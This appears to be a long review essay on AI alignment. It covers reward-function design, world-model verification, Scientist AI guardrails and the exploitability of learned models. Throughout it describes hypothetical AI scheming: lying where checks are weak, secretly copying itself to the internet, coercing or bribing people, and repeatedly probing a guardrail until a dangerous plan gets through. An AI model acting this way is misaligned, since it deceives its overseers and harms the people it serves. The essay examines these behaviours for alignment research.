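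Suppose, for illustration, that an agent earns a reward of 6 for honestly reporting partial success. A false report of complete success earns 10 if the trainer believes it and −10 if the trainer catches it. If the trainer catches a fraction p of false reports, lying earns 10 − 20p on average. That is 0 at p = 50%, so honesty earns more, but 8 at p = 10%, so lying earns more. The break-even point is p = 20%. A capable agent can lower p by lying only where nobody can check.

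An agent trained this way would learn that breaking rules undetected is generally a good idea. Byrnes expects that lesson to generalise into scheming, where the AI acts cooperative while looking for a chance to escape control or seize power. For instance, it might secretly copy itself to the internet and have the copy gather money and computing power. He applies the same reasoning to future language models if their competence comes overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning.

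The argument does not establish that an agent whose small lies go undetected would learn a general policy of deception. The agent could instead learn something narrower, such as that a particular grader misses a particular kind of error. Byrnes gives reasons to expect the broader lesson, but he cannot test this experimentally because no brain-like AGI exists.

He uses a thought experiment to explain why people often behave differently. An all-powerful being called Omega offers him a button that would vaporise a planet of happy aliens and get his wife a small bubble tea. He would refuse to press it even if nobody would ever know. An AI with a behaviourist reward would receive no penalty for pressing it, but a person would, because the human reward function can respond to thoughts. Just imagining the aliens' suffering, or what a friend would think, feels bad immediately.

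Byrnes calls such reward functions non-behaviourist. They need some way to read what the agent is thinking, much as an interpretability tool reads a neural network's internal activity. He suggests that the brain has a rudimentary version of such a tool built in. Curiosity rewards in AI are an existing example of non-behaviourist rewards, since they depend on what the agent already knows or expects, but he knows of few others.

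### The "Era of Experience" and the missing field

In their 2025 preprint *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, expect AI to become superhuman by learning mostly from its own experience. They also sketch a way to keep it aligned with what the user wants. A neural network would build the reward from measurable signals suited to the user's request. It might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken for "improve my fitness", or use exam results for "help me learn Spanish". The user would report how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust how it uses the signals.

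Byrnes agrees with their forecast but not their sketch. Working through the examples in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he argues that an AI rewarded for steps could attach the user's fitness tracker to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise under threat of death. An AI rewarded for exam results could bribe the examiner.

Silver and Sutton intend user feedback to catch such errors. Silver said on a podcast that a system that understood people's distress would change course as soon as it began causing any, though he added that he did not claim to have the answers. Byrnes replies that an AI can also raise its feedback score by coercing or altering the person giving the feedback. He also considers adjusting the mix, imagining a network that chooses weights for 100 signals and so has a 100-dimensional space of possible rewards. If every point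 in that space produces a dangerous AI, a clever way of moving through it does not help.

That last step assumes, as Byrnes has argued elsewhere, that every available mix is bad for a powerful agent. In a weak agent, his examples are mostly nuisances, which engineers can deal with by training the agent, seeing what it does, turning it off, changing the reward and trying again. Byrnes calls this the usual agent debugging loop and expects it to keep producing impressive and profitable systems for a long time. The loop breaks down when the agent can plan well enough to foresee the shutdown and hide whatever would prompt it.

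One could shorten the agent's horizon, for instance by rewarding only fitness over the next hour. Byrnes thinks this might help, but it would give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. He points out that some of Silver's colleagues at DeepMind, in work on a technique called MONA, treat effective strategies that people can't understand as a danger to avoid, while Silver and Sutton count them as an advantage.

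In December 2025 Byrnes called for a research field devoted to reward function design. He says a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning typically spends a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. Researchers in the parts of neuroscience closest to AI, he says, similarly study how reward updates the cortex and mostly ignore how the hypothalamus computes it.

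To show what brain-like learning can do, Byrnes contrasted a person who learns to drive in about a week with the 15 years and $5 billion that engineers spent on self-driving cars. One commenter replied that the learner already has more than a dozen years of experience, and that people spent a century redesigning roads and signs around human abilities. Another thought the proposed field would be just as useful for language models, since developers also train those with rewards whose effects they poorly understand.

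### Planting chosen desires

*My AGI safety research* (2025) describes both of Byrnes's plans. The first directly changes what the AI wants. Engineers would let the AI build a world model, find the internal pattern that represents a chosen concept, and edit the critic so that plans involving the concept score highly. The concept might be following the law, being subservient to people, or inventing a better solar cell. No one would have to define "following the law" in code, because the AI would already have learned what it means. Whether researchers can find such concepts reliably is a separate problem.

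Some of the chosen desires can concern how events unfold rather than how they turn out. In an older proposal that Byrnes reprints in *Reward Function Design*, the AI compares each plan with two concepts, "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and "the humans will remain in control", and combines the two scores. A plan that disempowers people now and restores their control later would satisfy "the humans will ultimately wind up in control", but not "the humans will remain in control". An AI that cares how events unfold has less reason to seize power. However, if the scores were combined as a weighted sum, enough paperclips could outweigh a loss of control, the same weakness that LeCun's guardrails have.

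Byrnes's main doubt is whether the edit will keep working as a brain-like AGI continues to learn. The AGI will think of options that did not exist when the engineers chose the concept, and the concept itself may change. Suppose engineers plant "the humans will remain in control" and the AI later finds a way to advise people so persuasively that they always agree with it. The old concept doesn't settle whether those people are still in control. The AI has to extend it to the new case, and may not do so as the engineers would have wanted.

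He is also uneasy about relying on a kind of motivation that no animal or person has ever had. Engineers could inspect the world model as it changed, but the revised introduction lists several obstacles. The model might have millions of entries, some of them as hard to describe as a good salesperson's instincts. Inspectors would have to keep pausing the AI to recheck the model, while a less careful competitor let its own AI run.

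### Sculpting desires too much or too little

Byrnes came to see his two plans as points on a spectrum. In a brain-like AGI, each reward adjusts the critic, so the agent's desires match the reward function more closely over time. He calls this sculpting.

Too much sculpting makes the AI's desires fit the reward function so closely that they reproduce its mistakes. If human approval is part of the reward, the AI learns to want approval by any means, including kidnapping the approver's family. This is reward hacking. In the extreme case, the AI takes over its own reward signal.

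Stopping the updates early would prevent the critic from learning some of those mistakes. A person who never tries the addictive drug benefits in this way, because the critic never learns how rewarding the drug is. But the AI would keep whatever desires it had at the time, which would depend on the accidents of its training, and it would have to extend them to new situations without correction. Byrnes thinks switching off the updates after a set time is too crude. Developers could instead block only certain updates in certain situations, but he has not found a rule for choosing them.

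Planting a desire and then protecting it from later rewards puts an AI towards the under-sculpted end. The alternative is to find a reward function that can safely keep shaping the critic. Byrnes's best lead is the human brain's reward function.

### Copying human social instincts

The second plan is to build something like human social drives into the reward function. Some people turn out wise and kind, so at least one set of innate drives can produce that result. Byrnes guesses that the genome encodes the relevant drives in the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code. In 2024 he proposed a circuit for them that involves small groups of cells in the hypothalamus. These cell groups are hypothetical, and he says the idea needs much more experimental data.

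*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) describes the effects of four drives and proposes leaving two of them out of an AI, because they produce pleasure in an enemy's suffering and a taste for picking fights. The two it would keep are sympathy reward and approval reward. Sympathy reward makes a person feel good when a friend seems happy and bad when the friend suffers. Approval reward works the same way, but applies when the friend is thinking about that person. For example, if Zoe is paying attention to someone and seems pleased, that person feels good.

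Approval reward also operates when Zoe is absent. Byrnes explains this with the example of a spider. The brain can have a built-in detector for a large spider in view, but not for the knowledge that one is behind the sofa. If the reward came only from the detector, a person could feel better by closing their eyes. Byrnes therefore thinks that part of the brain learns to predict the detector's response and triggers actual reward or punishment when a thought is similar enough to the real situation. In the same way, imagining Zoe's approval gives a little of the reward that her real approval would.

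According to *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), this probably happens thousands of times a day. It makes people proud of following norms even when nobody is watching. It also helps them carry out long plans. Someone saving for a car, for example, feels proud of saving long before getting the car. An engineer could not produce the same effect by secretly pressing a reward button whenever a robot followed the rules. Byrnes expects a robot rewarded this way to want someone to notice it following the rules.

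The AI needs both drives. With sympathy alone, it would maximise pleasure, like the robot with the morphine drip. The drive for approval counteracts this, because people disapprove of being drugged and an AI that took pride in respecting their wishes would not want to drug them.

Byrnes spends much of his July 2026 notes on his doubts about this plan. One doubt concerns which beings the AI would sympathise with. People respond to faces, voices and ways of moving, yet they still disagree about whether to sympathise with flies. An AI might extend too little sympathy to humans, or so much to teddy bears that it spends resources on their supposed welfare.

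A larger worry is how power would affect an AI's motives. Byrnes says that when he is tempted to lie, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed, but a superintelligence could be certain that nobody would catch it. He argues both sides in a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist. The optimist points out that people can be motivated by how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and that nobody tries to brainwash a cartoon character into admiring them. The pessimist answers that pride needs occasional contact with real approval and disapproval, and that people with unchecked power often go bad. The optimist offers the example of Lee Kuan Yew, who governed Singapore for 30 years and in Byrnes's view stayed fairly humble. But Lee still lived among people who could have turned against him, so his example is weak evidence of how an agent would behave if nobody could.

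Byrnes also worries that desires about outcomes might gradually displace desires about conduct. And an AI would not grow up with a human body, in a human society, at human speed, so the same drives could affect it quite differently.

Byrnes tentatively proposes what he calls a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI". It would take pride in working out what is true and telling people, even when they don't want to hear it, and its makers would ask it what to do next. An AI that simply wanted to please them might give them a convincing but wrong alignment plan. Byrnes doubts that specialists would spot the error, because they already disagree about which alignment plans would work.

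### Testing the claim about imitation

The February argument depends on imitation being limited. Byrnes wrote that language models relying on it would "never be able to figure things out way beyond the human-created training data". In May 2026, The Decoder reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. By July, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture in algebra is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that brute force was highly unlikely to have found it. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported that on 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the decades-old invariant subspace problem with a counterexample.

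These results are hard to reconcile with a strict reading of Byrnes's sentence, but they do not refute the more careful version he gave in replies to commenters. He asks readers to imagine millions of language models sealed in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans in a comparable position invented language, science and industry without outside help. Byrnes thinks today's language models could not do anything similar, because they have no good way to decide which new ideas to keep and then build on them indefinitely. A counterexample to a famous conjecture answers a question people had already posed, using concepts they had already developed, though settling an 80-year-old conjecture still goes well beyond what people had worked out.

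In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes estimated that 99% of a model's ability comes from imitation, and illustrated this with made-up probabilities of producing a difficult proof. An untrained network would succeed with probability 10⁻⁵⁰. Pretraining, the imitation stage, raises this to 0.1%, training on human or AI ratings to 1%, and reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers to 30%. On a logarithmic scale, pretraining accounts for 47 of the 49.5 factors of ten, or 95%.

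The result depends heavily on the example. If pretraining had raised the probability of a new kind of proof only to 10⁻²⁰, it would account for 30 of the 49.5 factors of ten, about 61%, and reinforcement learning would have to supply most of the rest. A probability that low is more plausible for a theorem nobody has proved than for a textbook exercise. Mathematics is also well suited to reinforcement learning, because a computer can check whether a formal proof is correct.

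Victor Levoso, a commenter on the February post, raised a related objection that reinforcement learning takes up a growing share of language models' training, so evidence from earlier models should count for less. Byrnes defended his view in July with *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026). One reader took from it that a model learns something from every token in imitation learning, but needs orders of magnitude more tokens to learn anything new from reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning may mostly improve how well the model chooses when to use reasoning strategies it already has.

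*RL in Name Only* (2025) offers some support on different grounds. It argues that developers usually simplify the setup of this stage so much that it hardly needs reinforcement learning methods. That is a reason not to equate today's language models with the agents Byrnes fears, but it doesn't show how far the training can move a model away from human text.

If reinforcement learning did produce the new mathematics, Byrnes's overall conclusion still holds, because language models would then be moving towards search, and he expects them to become more ruthless as they do. In *Foom & Doom 2* he cites reports from heavy users that models trained for reasoning lie and cheat more than their predecessors. These reports are weak evidence for a lasting trend, because some of the training tasks had bugs that rewarded cheating, and Byrnes told a commenter in 2025 that developers could probably correct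 the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 model without new ideas.

His argument therefore does not require language models to stop improving, and new capabilities alone cannot refute it, since he can attribute them to search. A better test is whether models become more callous as more of their ability comes from reinforcement learning.

### Could human goals survive the training?

Levoso suggested that a language model trained further by reinforcement learning could become a consequentialist with human-like goals, because it started as an imitation of people. It might even imitate the way people invent things, including their social instincts. Levoso thought developers would probably make such a system ruthless by accident, but felt that Byrnes had not answered the optimists' strongest argument.

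Another commenter thought today's methods had a more than 50% chance of producing "nice AIs", but was less confident about superintelligence. Developers already train models to have a considerate character, and they could keep doing so as the models learn. The commenter also argued that people interpret new experiences in light of their existing values, which often reinforces those values, and that an AI might do the same.

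Byrnes replies that an AI making centuries of discoveries would need continual changes to its weights, and some test for which changes to keep. If the test is whatever seems right to the model, he expects errors to accumulate until the system goes badly wrong. If the test is success at some objective, training on that objective will eventually weaken the niceness the model learned from human text.

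Developers could avoid dilution by continuing to include examples of good character in training. If these examples made up 5% of every update, their share would stay at 5% however long training went on. Nobody knows whether 5% would be enough to counteract the other 95%, and the commenter admitted to still working out how such learning would operate.

If developers do character training by rewarding the model for answers that look considerate, they are using a behaviourist reward, and Byrnes's argument about scheming applies. Training the model to imitate considerate people avoids that problem, but it requires examples of considerate behaviour in situations that no person has yet faced.

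## Proposals that keep the world model separate from the agent

Both of Byrnes's plans try to give an agent good motives. Other researchers want safety to depend less on what the agent wants. Some would build a world model outside the agent that people can check, and use it to decide which of the agent's actions to allow. Others would make the world model readable and build a new agent on top of it.

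### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs with three parts. A world model predicts how the AI's outputs will affect the outside world. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification, assuming the world model is right. The guarantee may be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation. The AI can be an opaque network trained in any way, because its outputs must pass verification.

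In the block-pushing example, suppose a glass stands at (3, 0) and the specification forbids the block from coming within 1.5 cm of it. The engineers don't know how slick the table is, so their world model allows each push to move the block straight ahead by anywhere from 2 to 4 cm. The agent proposes plan B, which starts with two pushes to the right from (0, 0). The verifier rejects it because any push lengths in that range would take the block through the glass. The agent then proposes plan D, which pushes up first. In the worst case, that push moves the block only 2 cm, and the block still passes 2 cm from the glass, so the plan is safe for every push length the model allows, including lengths nobody has tested.

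A specification is a hard limit, unlike LeCun's weighted guardrails. Dalrymple and colleagues also want an AI to be able to satisfy the specification completely, so that there is no pressure to keep optimising after that.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades world models by how much safety each kind would provide. At Level 1, the model is a trained black-box simulator, which describes most of the learned world models in use today. At Level 3, human experts have fully audited a model of causes and effects. At Level 4, a proof connects the model to the laws of physics. One system can mix levels, with a strict model of its own sensors and a looser one of society. Nobody can model people both accurately and readably, so the paper suggests that the model allow a set of possible behaviours and that the verifier check the specification against each.

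A guarantee holds only while its assumptions are true. If somebody waxes the table and a push moves the block 6 cm, the proof no longer applies. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest a monitor that checks for signs that the world model is wrong, and a trustworthy backup controller that can take over. Switching the system off is not always enough. A self-driving car, for example, still has to come to a safe stop.

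They argue that the effort is justified because testing can miss failures, especially if an AI behaves differently when it recognises a test. They compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

### ARIA's change of course

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple started at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes the original goal as a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits in a given application, such as balancing an electricity grid. The programme also had a political aim. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, that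 the founders hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through such gatekeepers.

In late 2025 ARIA cancelled the programme's machine-learning research and moved £18 million to software tools. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he would probably have selected no team for the research, because he expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary abilities soon. ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. Nora Ammann, who has since replaced Dalrymple as director, writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

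The programme now builds open-source tools that help AI agents write software, hardware designs and models with machine-checked proofs. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists a total budget of £59 million, of which £22 million goes to eight cybersecurity projects. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. The programme is due to end in 2027.

Cybersecurity is an urgent use for such tools, but it is an easier test of the original idea than a power grid would be. A program's behaviour follows from its code and the machine that runs it, and engineers can state many of its safety properties exactly, such as never reading memory outside a given region. Success would show that AI can produce proofs with much less work, but it would provide little evidence about whether anyone can write an adequate world model of a city or a hospital.

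### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the guaranteed-safe paper, leads a different project that relies on honest probability estimates where a full proof is infeasible. He founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build a predictor that has no goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how it would work in three stages.

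The first stage rewrites the training data to separate facts from claims. For example, a sentence saying that the Earth constantly accelerates upward becomes a record that this claim appeared in the Flat Earth Society's FAQ in 2025. Only measurements, program outputs and proven statements count as facts. The predictor would have to explain why people wrote what they did, rather than imitate their writing as a language model does. One possible explanation is that the claim is true.

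In the second stage, a neural network called the predictor learns to estimate the probability that a statement is true in a given context. It is trained to approximate the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability an ideal reasoner would assign after starting from a broad range of causal models and updating on the whole dataset. Because the statements can describe what would happen if someone took an action, the predictor is a world model in the narrow sense. A second network, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements that bear on the question, and the predictor can average over them.

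The third stage puts the predictor to work as a guardrail around an agent. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the danger is a server crash, which has a 1% chance of happening if the agent does nothing. Asked directly, the predictor puts the risk with the patch at 5%. The Explainer then suggests that the server may be running an outdated library. The predictor gives that a probability of 30%, with a 50% chance of a crash if it is true and 2% if it is false. The law of total probability combines these:

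P(crash) = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 16.4%

The guardrail compares the odds of harm with and without the action. The action raises those odds about fivefold according to the direct answer and about nineteenfold according to the averaged answer. If the designers allow at most a tenfold increase, the guardrail allows the patch under the direct answer and blocks it under the averaged one. When the predicted risk is too high, the system withholds its output and can fall back on a safer option. *Latent Coherence* (2026) notes more generally that a predictor which violates this law gives answers that depend on how the question is broken down. Scientist AI's training objective would penalise such disagreements.

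The most important rule is that nothing that happens after people use a prediction may feed back into training as a reward. This excludes reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes and choosing between saved versions of the network by how well they did in use. Bengio and colleagues call the rule consequence-invariance. They reason that an outcome that is hard to bring about by accident, such as deceiving overseers across thousands of queries, requires a signal to guide the search for it, and this training provides none.

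They turn this into a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share that dangerous predictors make up at any level of training loss, before training has favoured some predictors over others. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If dangerous predictors were never more than one in a billion and training multiplied their share by at most 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

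The bound is a theorem, but the values of R and C that make it reassuring are unproven. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a dangerous predictor must underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many queries. That is convincing if the errors are independent, but a single flaw can cause coordinated errors. For example, a network that never learned to represent one kind of poison would underestimate the harm of every plan that used it. C is meant to allow for training that happens to favour such flaws, but nobody has measured it in a real network.

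The theorem also measures danger by the ideal reasoner's beliefs rather than the truth, so it does not cover hazards missing from the data. It does not cover deliberate misuse, mistakes caused by limited computing power, or the safety of any agent built around the predictor either.

LawZero has not yet published a test of a complete Scientist AI, and its plan for rewriting the training data is still only a list of requirements. Its *Research* page lists an overview of the design, a paper on the dangers of AI agents, and one set of experiments, which used existing language models. The experimenters disturbed a model's internal activity at one sentence and asked it which sentence they had disturbed. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters identified the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy. This result is relevant to whether an AI might notice that it is being trained, but the experiments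 did not test whether a predictor can be free of goals.

In July 2026 Nvidia donated computing resources to LawZero, which said it would use them to train and evaluate core components (LawZero, 2026). Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Its immediate goal is a guardrail that other companies could attach to their models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*.

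### Reading the model, and rebuilding it

Thane Ruthenis, an independent alignment researcher, proposes starting from a world model that an AI has already learned. In *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, he argues that tools for seeing and editing everything an advanced AI knows about the world would be enough to align it, even if its plans and values stayed opaque. People value abstract things, and the hard part is making an AI pursue those things rather than easily measured proxies for them. With a readable world model, engineers could find the right concept and use it as the target.

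The concept might be human values, willingness to accept correction, or doing what the person giving an order meant. Engineers could then fine-tune the AI towards it, much as Byrnes would give an AI a desire. Or they could keep only the world model and train a new policy on top, so that none of the old AI's goals would carry over. With a better theory of intelligence, they might write the search procedure by hand.

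Ruthenis thinks the world model is the easiest part of an AI to interpret because so many other parts have to use it. A planner and many learned habits can all use the concept of a door only if the model stores its concepts in a consistent format. Researchers who worked out that format could decode the whole model at once.

Evidence on whether language models have a unified world model is mixed. Ruthenis cites an experiment in which researchers edited a model's weights to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model answered questions about the tower as if it stood in Rome, but did not bring it up when the conversation was about Rome. Ruthenis suspects that a unified world model becomes useful only to more capable systems, whose plans may draw on any fact they know. An agent designed around a world model already keeps its knowledge in one place, but engineers would still have to work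 out the format in which that knowledge is stored.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange et al., 2026) outlines an agent whose world model changes as it works. Engineers would write the task as a formal specification, and the system would learn a reward model from it. Verification would run throughout learning instead of once at the end. The agent would keep estimating how reliable its simplified model's predictions are. When it met something new, it would generate an addition to its world model or a new program, with a verifier guiding the search. For example, a warehouse robot that met a new kind of trolley might model how it rolls, work out a way to move it, and check the result before acting. The paper is a research agenda, published in a conference track for speculative ideas, and does not report a working system.

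### What the variables refer to

In all these designs, someone has to connect a human concept to a variable in a model. For example, a specification that no person may be hurt requires something in the world model to represent a person. Engineers can create that variable if they write the model by hand, but in a learned model the variables are learned too, and further learning may replace them.

Peter de Blanc studied the second problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An agent's ontology is the set of things that exist in its model. If the agent's goal refers to those things, the goal may become ill-defined when the agent adopts a better model. De Blanc proposed looking for the mapping between the two models that best preserves their behavior, and using it to transfer the old values to the new states.

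Suppose a household robot's old model has two states, "occupied" and "empty", and swinging the arm fast carries a penalty of 10 in an occupied room and 0 in an empty one. The new model adds a state for a room where somebody is asleep under a blanket. In the old model, such a room behaved 80% like an empty one, so the mapping gives a fast swing there a penalty of 0.2 × 10 = 2. The designers would have wanted 10, but the mapping transfers the old model's errors about which rooms are occupied along with its penalties.

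The Alignment Research Center's report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, examines how to find the right variable in a learned world model. Its main example is a model-based agent that guards a diamond in a vault. A network predicts what the cameras will show, and a search picks the actions whose predicted video looks best to people. A plan in which a thief takes the diamond and leaves a screen showing its picture in front of the camera looks as good as a plan that keeps the diamond safe. The network's latent state may well represent that the diamond is gone, because the network had to predict the theft to predict the video.

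One remedy is to train a second network, a reporter, to read the predictor's latent state and answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" People can supply correct answers for situations they understand. A reporter that translates the information in that state would fit those answers perfectly, but so would one that predicts what a person watching the video would believe. The two disagree only when the person has been fooled, and in those cases nobody can supply a correct label. Preferring simpler reporters doesn't guarantee a translator, because imitating the person may be simpler than translating if the predictor's concepts are very unlike human ones.

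Researchers have since trained probes that read facts from networks' internal states. Christiano's group turned to a method that does not need a translator. It learns what normally happens inside the predictor when it predicts that the camera will show the diamond, and raises an alarm when the same prediction arises in an unusual way. This would catch the screen if the internal difference were large enough to notice, but the method also has to ignore unusual but harmless cases.

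A theorem in John Wentworth and David Lorell's *Natural Latents* (2025) supports part of Ruthenis's hope by giving conditions under which one agent's concept must be recoverable from another agent's model. For example, either half of a thousand rolls of a loaded die is enough to estimate its bias, and once the bias is known, one half gives no further information about the other. Any model that accounts for what the two halves have in common must contain the bias in some form. Many everyday concepts may be like this. But the theorem assumes that the two agents make the same predictions, whereas the danger in the vault example arises because the AI predicts things the people do not.

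*Guaranteed-Safe AI*, an entry in an online review of alignment research, notes that this approach requires a solution to ontology but not to eliciting latent knowledge. An audited world model has no hidden knowledge to extract, but the specification still has to refer to the right parts of the model. Dalrymple and colleagues allow specifications written in logic whose basic terms, such as "person", are neural networks that nobody has interpreted, so a valid proof may still guarantee the wrong thing.

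Scientist AI uses ordinary-language statements as its variables, so it can assign a probability directly to "the diamond is in the vault." Bengio and colleagues say this eases the problem without fully solving it. It is still difficult to make the sentence mean that the diamond is there rather than that well-informed people would say so. They expect the model to learn the literal meaning because one fact can explain what many different sources say more compactly than imitating each source can, but they describe this as a premise that experiments would have to confirm. For the agent that Delgrange and colleagues envisage, the question of what the variables mean would come up again whenever it rebuilt its model. Measuring how well the new model predicts would not show whether its variable for a person still refers to people.

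### Can the model be accurate enough?

Dalrymple and colleagues consider the objection that the world is too complex to model well enough for a guarantee. They reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. If a plan is proven safe for n steps and the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, the plan is safe in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.1%, this lower bound is 99% for ten steps but 37% for a thousand. They therefore suggest approving a system for a limited period and then verifying it again. This works better for a robot arm than for a policy whose harm takes years to appear.

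They also reply that an AI could only take over by carrying out complicated plans reliably, so if such an AI is possible, accurate world models must be possible too. That seems right, but the accurate model might be the AI's own black box, at Level 1, while the model that people can audit is much cruder. An agent with a more accurate model than its checker's could find plans that the checker wrongly classifies as safe. A proof of safety would not prevent this, because it applies to the real world only if the checker's model is accurate.

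They also point out that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators could challenge a particular assumption. A readable model may also be easier to produce than a readable policy, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well.

### The cost of proof

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that proving even simple properties of software takes a lot of specialist work. Ammann cites a US defence research programme in which verified components, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks on real vehicles, one of them a helicopter with people aboard. But the effort of writing proofs scaled poorly with the size of the system.

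Proponents answer that AI can write the proofs. Finding a proof is much harder than checking one, and a few hundred lines of human-written code can do the checking, so people can trust a proof without trusting the AI that produced it. *AI and World Models* (2026) proposes an "Engineer AI" based on this principle, which would remake its safety case every time it ran and have non-AI software check the proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues add that once good specifications and tools exist, each new system should take less work to verify.

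A proof checker cannot establish whether the specification was the right one. Ammann writes that as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, so people will have to audit those. Her programme is developing tools that show people edge cases and hidden assumptions. She leaves open how much AI can help, since that depends partly on how well aligned the AI is.

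### Does a predictor stay harmless when people act on it?

Publishing a prediction can change the outcome it predicts. Suppose a bank's savers see a published forecast of the chance that it will fail. If the forecast is 5%, few of them withdraw their money, and the bank has a 5% chance of failing. If the forecast is 90%, they rush to withdraw, and it has a 90% chance of failing. Either forecast would be accurate, so a predictor trained to be accurate about the results of its own announcements could learn to choose the forecast that is easiest to fulfil.

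Bengio and colleagues answer that their predictor would treat the announcement as an action someone might take, and estimate what would follow from each version. Training would not reward the predictor for preferring one version, so it would have no incentive to favor either outcome for the bank. Separate code, which people could inspect, would choose between the two forecasts by stated criteria such as safety, so the system as a whole would still determine what happens to the bank.

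The rule against learning from consequences would also be hard to keep over time. Bengio and colleagues allow later training runs to include records of what happened after earlier predictions as ordinary data, but they forbid choosing future predictors by the results their predictions brought about. A company that kept whichever version its customers found most useful would break this rule, and competition between companies could select predictors in the same way without anyone intending it.

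An agent attached to the system may also search for plans that get past the guardrail. Suppose the guardrail wrongly clears one dangerous plan in 10,000, and its errors are independent. An agent that submits 10,000 dangerous plans then has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, even though the predictor has no goals. Designers could limit the number of attempts or call in a person after the first few refusals.

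## What has been proved about agents that optimise over a model

A planner that picks the plan its world model scores highest tends to pick one whose score is too high, even if it isn't looking for the model's errors. Suppose all the plans it compares are equally good, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest score will be too high by about 1.5 on average with 10 plans, about 2.5 with 100, and about 3.9 with 10,000.

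The model in this example is unbiased, since its errors average to zero across all plans. Choosing the plan with the highest score introduces bias, because that plan is usually one the model scored too high. A wider search makes this bias worse, though only slowly when errors follow a bell curve. If the model scores a few plans far too high, like the disastrous one in Byrnes's example of a faulty critic, a wide search will probably pick one of them.

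A planner can overrate a plan and still choose well. If the plans' real values and the model's errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the best-scoring of 100 plans will look about 3.5 better than average and really be about 1.8 better, so the planner still gains from searching, but less than the model predicted. The errors do harm when they put a worse plan ahead of a better one.

### Wrong rankings

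*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), by researchers at Edinburgh and Stanford, builds its definition of model exploitation on rankings of this kind. Let T be the real dynamics of an environment and T′ the learned model. J_T(π) is the total reward that a policy π earns on average under T, with later rewards discounted. T and T′ are exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

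J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

In other words, π is better in reality but π′ is better according to the model. Plans C and B on the slick table are such a pair, because C was really better but the model ranked B higher. The definition is broad, because a single wrong ranking anywhere in the set of policies satisfies it, even if no planner would choose the overrated policy.

In 2022, Joar Skalse and colleagues defined reward hacking in the same form, with two reward functions in place of two transition models. The new paper proves that any exploitable pair of models can be used to construct a second reward function that is hackable with respect to the original, but that the reverse does not always hold. If the reward depends only on the agent's action and the policies ignore the state, every transition model gives the same ranking of the policies, so no pair of models is exploitable.

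The main theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that the set of policies contains an open set, meaning some policy together with every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to its own. Under these assumptions, any two models, excluding those under which every policy is equally good, either rank all the policies in the set identically or are exploitable. A learned model is unlikely to rank a continuous range of policies perfectly, so exploitation is close to unavoidable.

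The proof considers small changes to a policy. If some change raises the policy's value under T and lowers it under T′, then small steps in that direction and its opposite give two policies that the models rank in opposite orders. To avoid this, every small change throughout the open set would have to affect value in the same direction under both models. But a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, so if this held in one region, it would hold for all policies, and the models would rank them identically.

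The theorem still applies if the agent is restricted to policies within some small distance of the best achievable value, or to policies that are nearly deterministic. However, it guarantees only that a wrongly ranked pair of policies exists. The two policies could differ in value by a millionth, and a search might never find them.

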